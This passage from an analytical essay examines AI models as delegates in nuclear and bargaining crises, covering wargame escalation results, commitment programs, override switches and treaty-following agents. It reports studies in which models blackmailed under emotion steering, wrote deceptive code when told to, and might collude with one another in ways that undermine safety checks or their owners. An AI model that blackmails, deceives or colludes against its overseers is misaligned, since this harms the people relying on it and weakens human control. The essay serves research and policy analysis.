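GPT-5.2 became much more willing to use nuclear weapons under a deadline, but its reasoning stayed calm. In its notes from the final turns, it weighed drawbacks and alternatives much as it had in the open-ended games. The deadline made giving way worse, and even the calm defender in the first section would retaliate once giving way was worse than retaliating. Claude weighed consequences just as coolly and won all six of its open-ended games against rivals. Under the earlier distinction between calm, predictable and unwilling defenders, GPT-5.2's weakness in the open-ended games was its unwillingness to retaliate, made worse by being easy to predict.

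The tournament cannot show whether anger would have helped, because nobody instructed a model to play an angry leader, and Gemini wrote in its notes that its bravado was a calculated performance. The tournament is also weak evidence about deterrence in general, because victory depended on taking territory.

Calm may matter more in the target of a threat than in the side making it. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, and that models may treat nuclear war so abstractly because they feel no fear. But a calm target that fully weighed the harm of a disaster would still back down once the risk became greater than it would accept. Perhaps the opponents in the tournament didn't back down because they felt no fear, or perhaps because their instructions and the scoring made nuclear war look no worse than defeat. Running the same scenarios with a large, explicit penalty for any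 nuclear use could test these explanations.

### Other games and newer models

League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a centre of American nuclear weapons research, found much less escalation in their own game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes three runs of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first two runs, the models set their own goals and found ways to avoid war, even after the analysts gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

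League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals a game sets, while others blame the models' training data, which contain much Cold War writing about coercion. They are cautious about drawing conclusions from three runs. Their players could make any move they liked, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list, so the list may explain some of the difference. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model and scenario, changing the goals and the list of moves separately.

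If they are right, a model's willingness to fight depends heavily on the objective its principal gives it. A government could then make a calm delegate firmer by giving it a firmer objective, but would still have to convince the other side that it had done so.

They also quote Payne's finding that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the same figure for nuclear threats. Payne's paper reports both results. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95%.

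Nobody appears to have repeated the tournament with later models. The closest study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini, multiple-choice questions about how to advise a country in 151 situations. Of these, 76 were crises in which the choices ranged from not escalating to using nuclear weapons. In those crises, the models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Claude never recommended nuclear use.

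These rates are far below those in the tournament, but the two cannot be compared directly, because a model answering a single question has no opponent, no losses to recover and no deadline. The questions do offer a small test of whether pressure overcomes GPT-5.2's restraint. When Jensen and colleagues also told GPT-5.2 that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option, it chose nuclear threats or use 4.2 percentage points more often. The effect was statistically significant but much smaller than the change in the tournament.

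The country the models advised mattered more. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. This difference is a reason to take seriously the effect of describing State Beta's leader as unpredictable.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models every question five times. Gemini was the most consistent, giving the same answer each time to 72% of the crisis questions, compared with 43% for all the models together. They tested a different version of Gemini from the one in the tournament, but the result still counts against the idea that Gemini is erratic by nature.

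Testing a copy of a delegate may not show what the delegate will do, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. For 24% of the crisis questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. If a delegate would choose a nuclear option in a fifth of runs, a single rehearsal would miss this 80% of the time, and five rehearsals would all miss it about a third of the time. With enough rehearsals, an opponent could learn the odds but not what the delegate would do in a real crisis. A calm machine can therefore be unpredictable because its choices are partly random. But Jensen and colleagues set the models to include some randomness in their answers, and an owner could reduce it.

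### Emotion-like states inside a model

Researchers at Anthropic studied emotion in a language model through its internal activity, whereas the evidence so far has come from what models write. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, such as anger, calm or desperation. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a pattern specific to that emotion.

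They could then strengthen a pattern while the model worked on something else, a technique called steering. In one experiment, the model chose repeatedly between pairs of activities, and the researchers scored each activity with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Strengthening the "hostile" pattern while the model read about an activity lowered that activity's rating by 303 points on average, while strengthening "blissful" raised it by 212.

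Sofroniew and colleagues also report that such patterns affect how often the model resorts to blackmail. Blackmail involves threatening to harm someone who does not comply, so an emotion-like state can change how readily a model makes threats. They say the patterns push the model towards what a person with that emotion might do, but stress that this does not mean the model feels anything. To support Frank's theory, the state would also have to make the model more likely to carry out a threat even when doing so harms its own interests, and the other side would have to know about it.

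Frank's argument also requires the emotion to last until the threat is tested. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood in the model's internal activity. Its emotion patterns track whichever emotion is relevant to the passage it is processing, although the model can look back at earlier text. If so, a delegate's "anger" at a broken promise may last only as long as its text includes the promise and the breach, and an owner who wanted to back down could delete those passages.

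An owner might also calm the model directly. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, thinks the experiments suggest that "psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models (*How emotions affect LLMs*). That would be a sensible precaution against a delegate becoming hostile by mistake, but an enemy who knew about it would have less reason to fear the hostility.

Nobody has yet published a crisis game in which researchers steer one player's emotion-like states and measure whether its threats work better. Such a game would test Frank's idea more directly than comparing GPT-5.2 with Gemini, because the two players could be copies of the same model with the same instructions. It would also show why it is hard to verify a delegate's temper by reading its instructions, since steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its prompt.

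## Commitments written into software

A government that cannot rely on a delegate's temper could instead give a calm delegate a short program that orders it to retaliate. The other side would read the program before deciding what to do. The delegate would not need to be angry, because it would have no choice about whether to retaliate.

One game can test most of this proposal. Two sides, A and B, each send a delegate into a dispute, and each delegate either yields or stands firm. A's result comes first in each cell.

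| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| A stands firm | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

Suppose A publishes the program "always stand firm" and cannot change it afterwards. B reads it and can lose 10 by yielding or 100 by standing firm, so B yields and A gains 10. The program commits A the way throwing away the steering wheel commits a driver in Chicken. But software also lets each side's program read the other's and respond to it.

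### Programs that read each other

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs, each able to read the other, where neither side would gain by submitting a different program while the other side keeps its own. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the idea to a 1988 article by Howard. Tennenholtz developed it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

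Suppose both sides in the game above submit a program that yields if the other program is identical to it and otherwise stands firm. The programs match, so both delegates yield and neither side loses anything. If B submits any other program, A's program stands firm. B's delegate can then yield and lose 10, stand firm and lose 100, or choose at random and lose an amount in between on average. All of these are worse than losing nothing, so B has no reason to change its program, and neither does A.

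If B switched to "always stand firm", a calm A would rather lose 10 than 100, but A's program would stand firm without consulting A. Tennenholtz's own example was a prisoner's dilemma in which two programmers decide whether to share disk space. The punishment for a mismatch is to stop sharing, which a selfish player would do anyway. In our game the punisher can lose 100 by punishing, so the program contains a real threat.

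Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any result the players could reach by playing the game, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself against opponents trying to minimize its payoff. In our game that guaranteed payoff is −10, because a delegate that yields never loses more. So both sides can get 0, but A can also get 10 while B gets −10, or the reverse. Two programs could even stand firm 30% of the time each, which leads to disaster 9% of the time, and each side then loses 9 on average. Neither side would switch programs, because it would then lose at least 10. Programs that can read each other's code make peace possible, but the two sides still have to agree on which programs to submit.

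Both sides also have to copy the program text perfectly. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle. If B's copy contains one extra space, the texts differ, both delegates stand firm and both sides lose 100. A 2% chance of such a slip gives each side an expected loss of 2. Cooper and colleagues study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts, so that two programs that act the same way are treated the same.

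*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, a program from earlier work by Critch and colleagues that cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other first. The result doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it also holds if "cooperate" means "yield". As long as the proof system proves only true statements, the program never yields to a rival that stands firm.

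These conditional programs have a weakness that does not appear in the prisoner's dilemma. Against "always stand firm", all of them stand firm too, and both sides lose 100. If B has already committed to "always stand firm", A does better to submit "always yield" and lose 10. Conditional programs therefore protect a side only when its rival has not yet committed itself, and can leave it worse off otherwise.

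### A commitment the rival may misread

So far B has read A's program without error. A real rival may have to rely on spies' reports of what the program does, or may never be told that it exists, as with Perimeter.

Let e be the probability that B misreads "always stand firm" as a program that will yield. B then stands firm, and both sides lose 100. A's average return is

10(1 − e) − 100e = 10 − 110e.

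The expected payoff is 4.5 when e is 5% and −12 when e is 20%. Both sides get 0 by yielding, so the commitment gives a better result only when e is below 1/11, or about 9%.

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that even a slight chance of error in observing a commitment eliminates the advantage of committing first. The defender from the first section, which loses 20 if it lets a challenge pass and 100 if it retaliates, shows why. Suppose it can install an automatic retaliation system for 1 unit, and the challenger's spies are wrong 1% of the time about whether the system exists.

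In the only stable practice where neither side acts at random, the defender never installs the system and loses 20 every time. The challenger dismisses any report of a system as a mistake and goes ahead, so a defender that installed one anyway would lose 101 instead of 20. A practice of always installing the system would collapse. The challenger would be certain that it exists and would stay at home whatever the spies said, so the defender could save 1 unit by installing nothing.

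In the game between A and B, the same argument does less damage, but it does mean that publishing the program no longer guarantees that A wins. The outcome in which A stands firm and B yields is stable even if B cannot see A's program at all. But the reverse outcome is stable too. If B is convinced that A will yield, it can assume it has misread the published program and stand firm, and A then does best to yield.

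*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, a reply to Bagwell, shows that his result depends on excluding random choices. If the players can randomise and errors are rare, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In this equilibrium, our defender installs the system about 92% of the time. When the spies report no system, there is a 10% chance that they missed one, which is exactly the challenger's threshold. The challenger goes ahead after about 5% of such reports. The defender loses about 1.05 on average, compared with 1 if the spies never made mistakes and 20 if it had no system.

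Laboratory evidence favours the reply. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* describes an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's that differed in the quality of the second player's information. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. They may not have reasoned as far as his argument requires, and a government might not either.

A rival may also have to spend money or effort to inspect a commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if observing the first player's move takes even a little money or effort, the commitment becomes worthless. A rival that is sure what it would find has no reason to inspect, and if it never does, the other side gains nothing by committing. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) describes an exception in contests where the second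 player can buy more or less accurate information. In these contests, an equilibrium with random choices fully preserves the value of commitment. A government that wants its program to deter rivals should still make the program easy to inspect.

A secret instruction is a worse commitment than a misread one. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) found that a contract hidden from outsiders cannot commit the person who signs it if everybody knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of managing an agent, and that the agent and the principal have the same preferences over income and effort. In our game, B cannot respond to an instruction it cannot see, so the best secret instruction A can give is whatever A would have chosen for itself. But *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) shows that in games with several moves in which both sides can sign contracts, secret contracts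 can sometimes support outcomes that a player free to reconsider would abandon.

### Racing to commit

If A can gain 10 by committing first, so can B, and both may commit before either sees what the other has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives an example in which two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both can end up committed to demands that total 120%.

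Suppose each side in our game chooses whether to lock in "always stand firm" without seeing the other's choice, and yields if it does not lock in. If B locks in with probability p, A gets 10 − 110p by locking in and −10p by holding back. These are equal when p is 10%. In the equilibrium where both sides use the same probability, each locks in 10% of the time, both do so 1% of the time, and each loses 1 on average. Neither side is angry or confused, yet both do worse than the 0 they would get if neither could commit and both delegates yielded.

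The race also discourages testing. Suppose another month of tests would remove a 4% chance that a bug turns A's expected win into a disaster. That is worth 4% of 110 units, or 4.4 units. But if the delay makes B 25 percentage points more likely to lock in first, A loses an expected 25% of the 20-unit difference between winning and yielding, or 5 units. So a side that weighs these figures calmly skips the tests.

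An obvious remedy is to commit to standing firm unless the other side has already committed. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this is enough. If B sees that A will back down when faced with an unconditional demand, B has a reason to make one. A then loses 10 and may regret including the exception. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues that even extremely capable agents can make incompatible demands, because they can start from different assumptions or reason differently with limited computing power.

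Conditional commitments work in ordinary commerce. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A rival that cuts its price then gains no customers, so every seller does best by charging the monopoly price. The sellers rarely have to carry out the promise, but their customers pay more because of it. Shops can change their prices the following week, whereas neither side can undo a disaster after a threat is carried out.

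### An owner who can intervene

A commitment to stand firm is also less credible if A can switch the delegate off. If B defies the delegate, a calm A would rather override it and lose 10 than let it stand firm and lose 100, so B again has reason to doubt the threat.

The override does not have to be impossible, however. Let v be the probability that A manages to intervene in time. If B stands firm, it gains 10 with probability v and loses 100 otherwise. If it yields, it loses 10. Standing firm is better for B only if

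10v − 100(1 − v) > −10,

which means that v must exceed 90/110, or about 82%. If the override works only 80% of the time, B should yield. An unreliable off switch is a version of Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, and it cuts A's average loss from 100 to 28 if B defies the threat anyway.

A will have difficulty convincing B of that 80%, because A owns the computers and can patch the program, restore an earlier version, cut the power or send a different delegate. Each is another way for A to back down, and B cannot inspect them all. Governments that have promised human control over nuclear weapons have also promised, in effect, to keep a working override.

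Cold War planners faced this choice with aircraft. Slantchev describes how the United States kept some bombers in the air and had them head for their targets automatically in a crisis. If a recall order failed to arrive, they could have started a war after the crisis was over. Planners therefore had them fly only as far as holding points outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they received an explicit order to attack. A communications failure would then not start a war, but an enemy could stop the attack by blocking the order. Anyone programming a delegate has to decide what it should do if it loses contact with its owner.

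The owner could also give the AI delegate's override switch to someone less willing to use it, such as an ally with more at stake. Slantchev mentions serious proposals to give West Germany direct control over NATO nuclear weapons in Europe, because the Germans could more convincingly threaten to use them against an invasion. An ally holding the switch, however, might refuse to stop the delegate even when it is responding to a false alarm.

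Automatic retaliation is already routine in trade. Slantchev notes that many countries automatically impose tariffs when another country subsidises its exports to them. A government can publish the rule in advance, and a mistaken tariff does far less damage than a mistaken missile launch. Software commitments are likely to be most useful in disputes like this, where the stakes are low enough for owners not to intervene.

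### Reading a trained model

Most of the argument so far depends on the program being short enough to read. A language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can find the rule in them that decides whether it will retaliate. B could compare two model files to check that they are identical, as Tennenholtz's program does with text. But A and B are unlikely to use the same model, and even identical models behave differently if their instructions differ.

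Duclaux and colleagues extend the theory to programs that have only partial information about their opponents. For example, a program might be able to question the other side's model without seeing inside it, or might know only which company built it. In their framework, each program receives a set of probabilities about which program it faces, and the designer decides how informative those probabilities are. The theory reduces to ordinary program equilibrium if the probabilities identify the opponent exactly, and to the original game if they reveal nothing. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation programs could sustain and how much survived when successful programs spread.

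In our game, even an imperfect test can be useful. Suppose each delegate tests the other, yields if the other passes and stands firm if it fails. If each test wrongly fails an honest delegate with probability f, and the errors are independent, both delegates stand firm with probability f², and each side loses 100f² on average. If f is 10%, this loss is 1 unit, the same as in the race, and if f is 5%, it is a quarter of a unit. With Tennenholtz's text comparison, by contrast, one stray character makes both programs stand firm.

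The test also does not need to catch every cheat. If B secretly runs "always stand firm" and passes A's test with probability g, B's average result is 110g − 100, which is positive only if B passes more than about 91% of the time. However, A also loses 100 whenever it catches B, so A must value the protection enough to accept that risk.

Duclaux and colleagues are interested in cooperation partly because they worry about its risks. Some safety methods depend on AI systems checking one another, and systems that read each other well may find it easier to collude. Two delegates might also settle a dispute in a way that suits the delegates but neither of their owners.

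### What happens when language models read code

Legibility is less of a problem if the model writes a short program that acts for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can read and write such programs. They collected 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model read a strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. They also removed comments, replaced strategy names and, in the hardest version, scrambled every name in the code.

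| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models clearly followed the logic of the code, since scrambling the names made little difference. But o4-mini misread 12% of the original programs. If B misread A's commitment at that rate, publishing "always stand firm" would lose A 3.6 units on average, because the error rate is above the 9% limit. The comparison is harsh, because many of the strategies were much more complicated than a program that always does the same thing, and newer models probably read code better. The models did significantly worse on strategies that involved chance, so they may be more likely to misread a threat that works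 by lottery.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of a model called Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. Each match lasted ten rounds of programming, and between rounds each player could read the other's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some players only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive when it helped.

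Only the deceptive players often wrote code designed mainly to mislead, according to another language model that classified the programs, but they did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of many generations, honest and deceptive players could both persist in the prisoner's dilemma, while players that simply maximised their score took over in the coin game. So readable code did not reliably eliminate deception.

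The programs also inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and later responded mainly to its record of past moves, so reputation seems to have replaced inspection. No one can safely build up such a record for a threat of disaster, and neither game included anything like the −100 outcome. The experiments therefore show that models can use readable code, but not that they would give way to a threat written in it.

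A short program's value as a commitment also depends on the condition that triggers it. "Retaliate if B imposes a tariff above 20%" is easy to write and check, but "retaliate if B threatens A's vital interests" requires a model or a person to judge whether the condition is met, so B again has to guess what they will decide.

### Making a clash less costly

If both sides might commit at once, they could try to reduce the damage from a clash without weakening their threats. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes a way to do this. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, and this kind is "safe" because it does not depend on predicting how the delegates will play.

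In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert full of oil. Each lets a commission decide whether to demand it. If both demand it with their armies, they fight a war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 1. Sending a leader without an army would be cheaper if both countries did it, but a country that does so invites invasion, so by default both send armies.

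Each parliament could instead order its commission to send only a leader, and pay the commission as if a clash between two leaders were as bad as a war. Each order applies only if the other country gives the same one. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before and should make the same demands, but when both demand the desert, two leaders quarrel and each country gets 1 instead of −3. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average result rises from 0.75 to 1.

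In our game, this would mean that the delegates keep treating a clash as a loss of 100, while the owners arrange for the actual loss to be only 20. In the race, each side still locks in 10% of the time, but its average loss falls from 1 to 0.2. If the delegates responded to the actual loss instead, each would lock in 50% of the time and both sides would lose 5 on average. Because the delegates would lock in more often, both sides would be worse off than if a clash still meant a loss of 100.

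Owners have the same temptation. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a side that expects such protection may make higher demands. Its researchers are trying to define what a delegate must show to rule this out. One proposal is that the delegate should make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part.

The method helps most when the sides disagree about who would win. In our game, a plan for both to yield is worth 0 to each, so either side will refuse it if it expects to win 10. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, deal with this by having the players first play a symbolic version of the game, whose result determines what they actually do. The table shows their example, a version of Chicken.

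| Symbolic choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The agreement moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so each player's preferences between its choices stay the same. When one player dares and the other swerves, they take an option worth 8 to the player who dared and 0 to the other, and the player who dared pays the other 3. When both dare, a lottery gives them a real collision five times in twelve and otherwise lets both swerve. Each player expects at least as much from the new game as from the original. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe improvements more common and larger than earlier methods did.

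The collision in their example still happens sometimes. The players must also be able to bind themselves to the agreement before either has locked in a demand, and if they prefer different agreements, they have a new bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) approaches this through renegotiation. Each program keeps its original demand, but if the demands clash and both programs allow renegotiation, they move to an outcome that is better for both.

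In an extreme example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one side demands half of what is at stake, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it does not get it. Under renegotiation, both keep their demands, but if they fail to agree, they fight without the device. The Center's researchers say that the existing proof that each side would choose renegotiation depends on assumptions about what each side believes an uncooperative rival would do. They also note that each side must be able to check how the other's program would have behaved in situations that never arose, which is harder than checking what it did.

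*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that the parties can verify after the event. Such commitments would suit trade, where a side that breaks its word can lose future business. They are much less useful if breaking the agreement means that a war has already begun.

### Agents that follow treaties

States could also program restraint into their AI agents. *Treaty-Following AI*, by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, proposes agents that follow their principals' instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty the state has chosen to make binding on them. The proposal builds on law-following AI, an idea that LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) trace to Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues.

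Treaty-following agents are a commitment device, but they mainly support promises. An agent that refuses to launch an unlawful attack assures the other side that complying is safer, and a reputation for madness destroys that assurance. In the first section's example, the probability of retaliation needed to deter was 10% plus 0.9 times the risk of punishment after compliance. If treaty-following agents cut that risk from 10% to 2%, the probability needed falls from 19% to about 12%, so the defender's threat can be less credible and still deter.

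Treaty-following does not by itself make retaliation more likely, because refusing certain orders does not oblige the agent to punish anyone. A treaty could require a response to specified attacks, but the agent would then have to judge whether an attack had occurred and who was responsible. A state that disliked the agent's judgment could argue that the agent had misread the treaty.

The obstacles described in the rest of this section apply here too. The other side has to know that an agent really follows the treaty, that its owner has not retrained it, and that no unrestricted agent is doing the forbidden work. Maas and Olasunkanmi present their proposal partly as an answer to states' reluctance to accept monitoring, and to loopholes that states or lawless agents might easily exploit. But a state that will not let inspectors see its agents is asking others to take its word about them, and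 in our game a side that trusts a false promise to yield loses 10.
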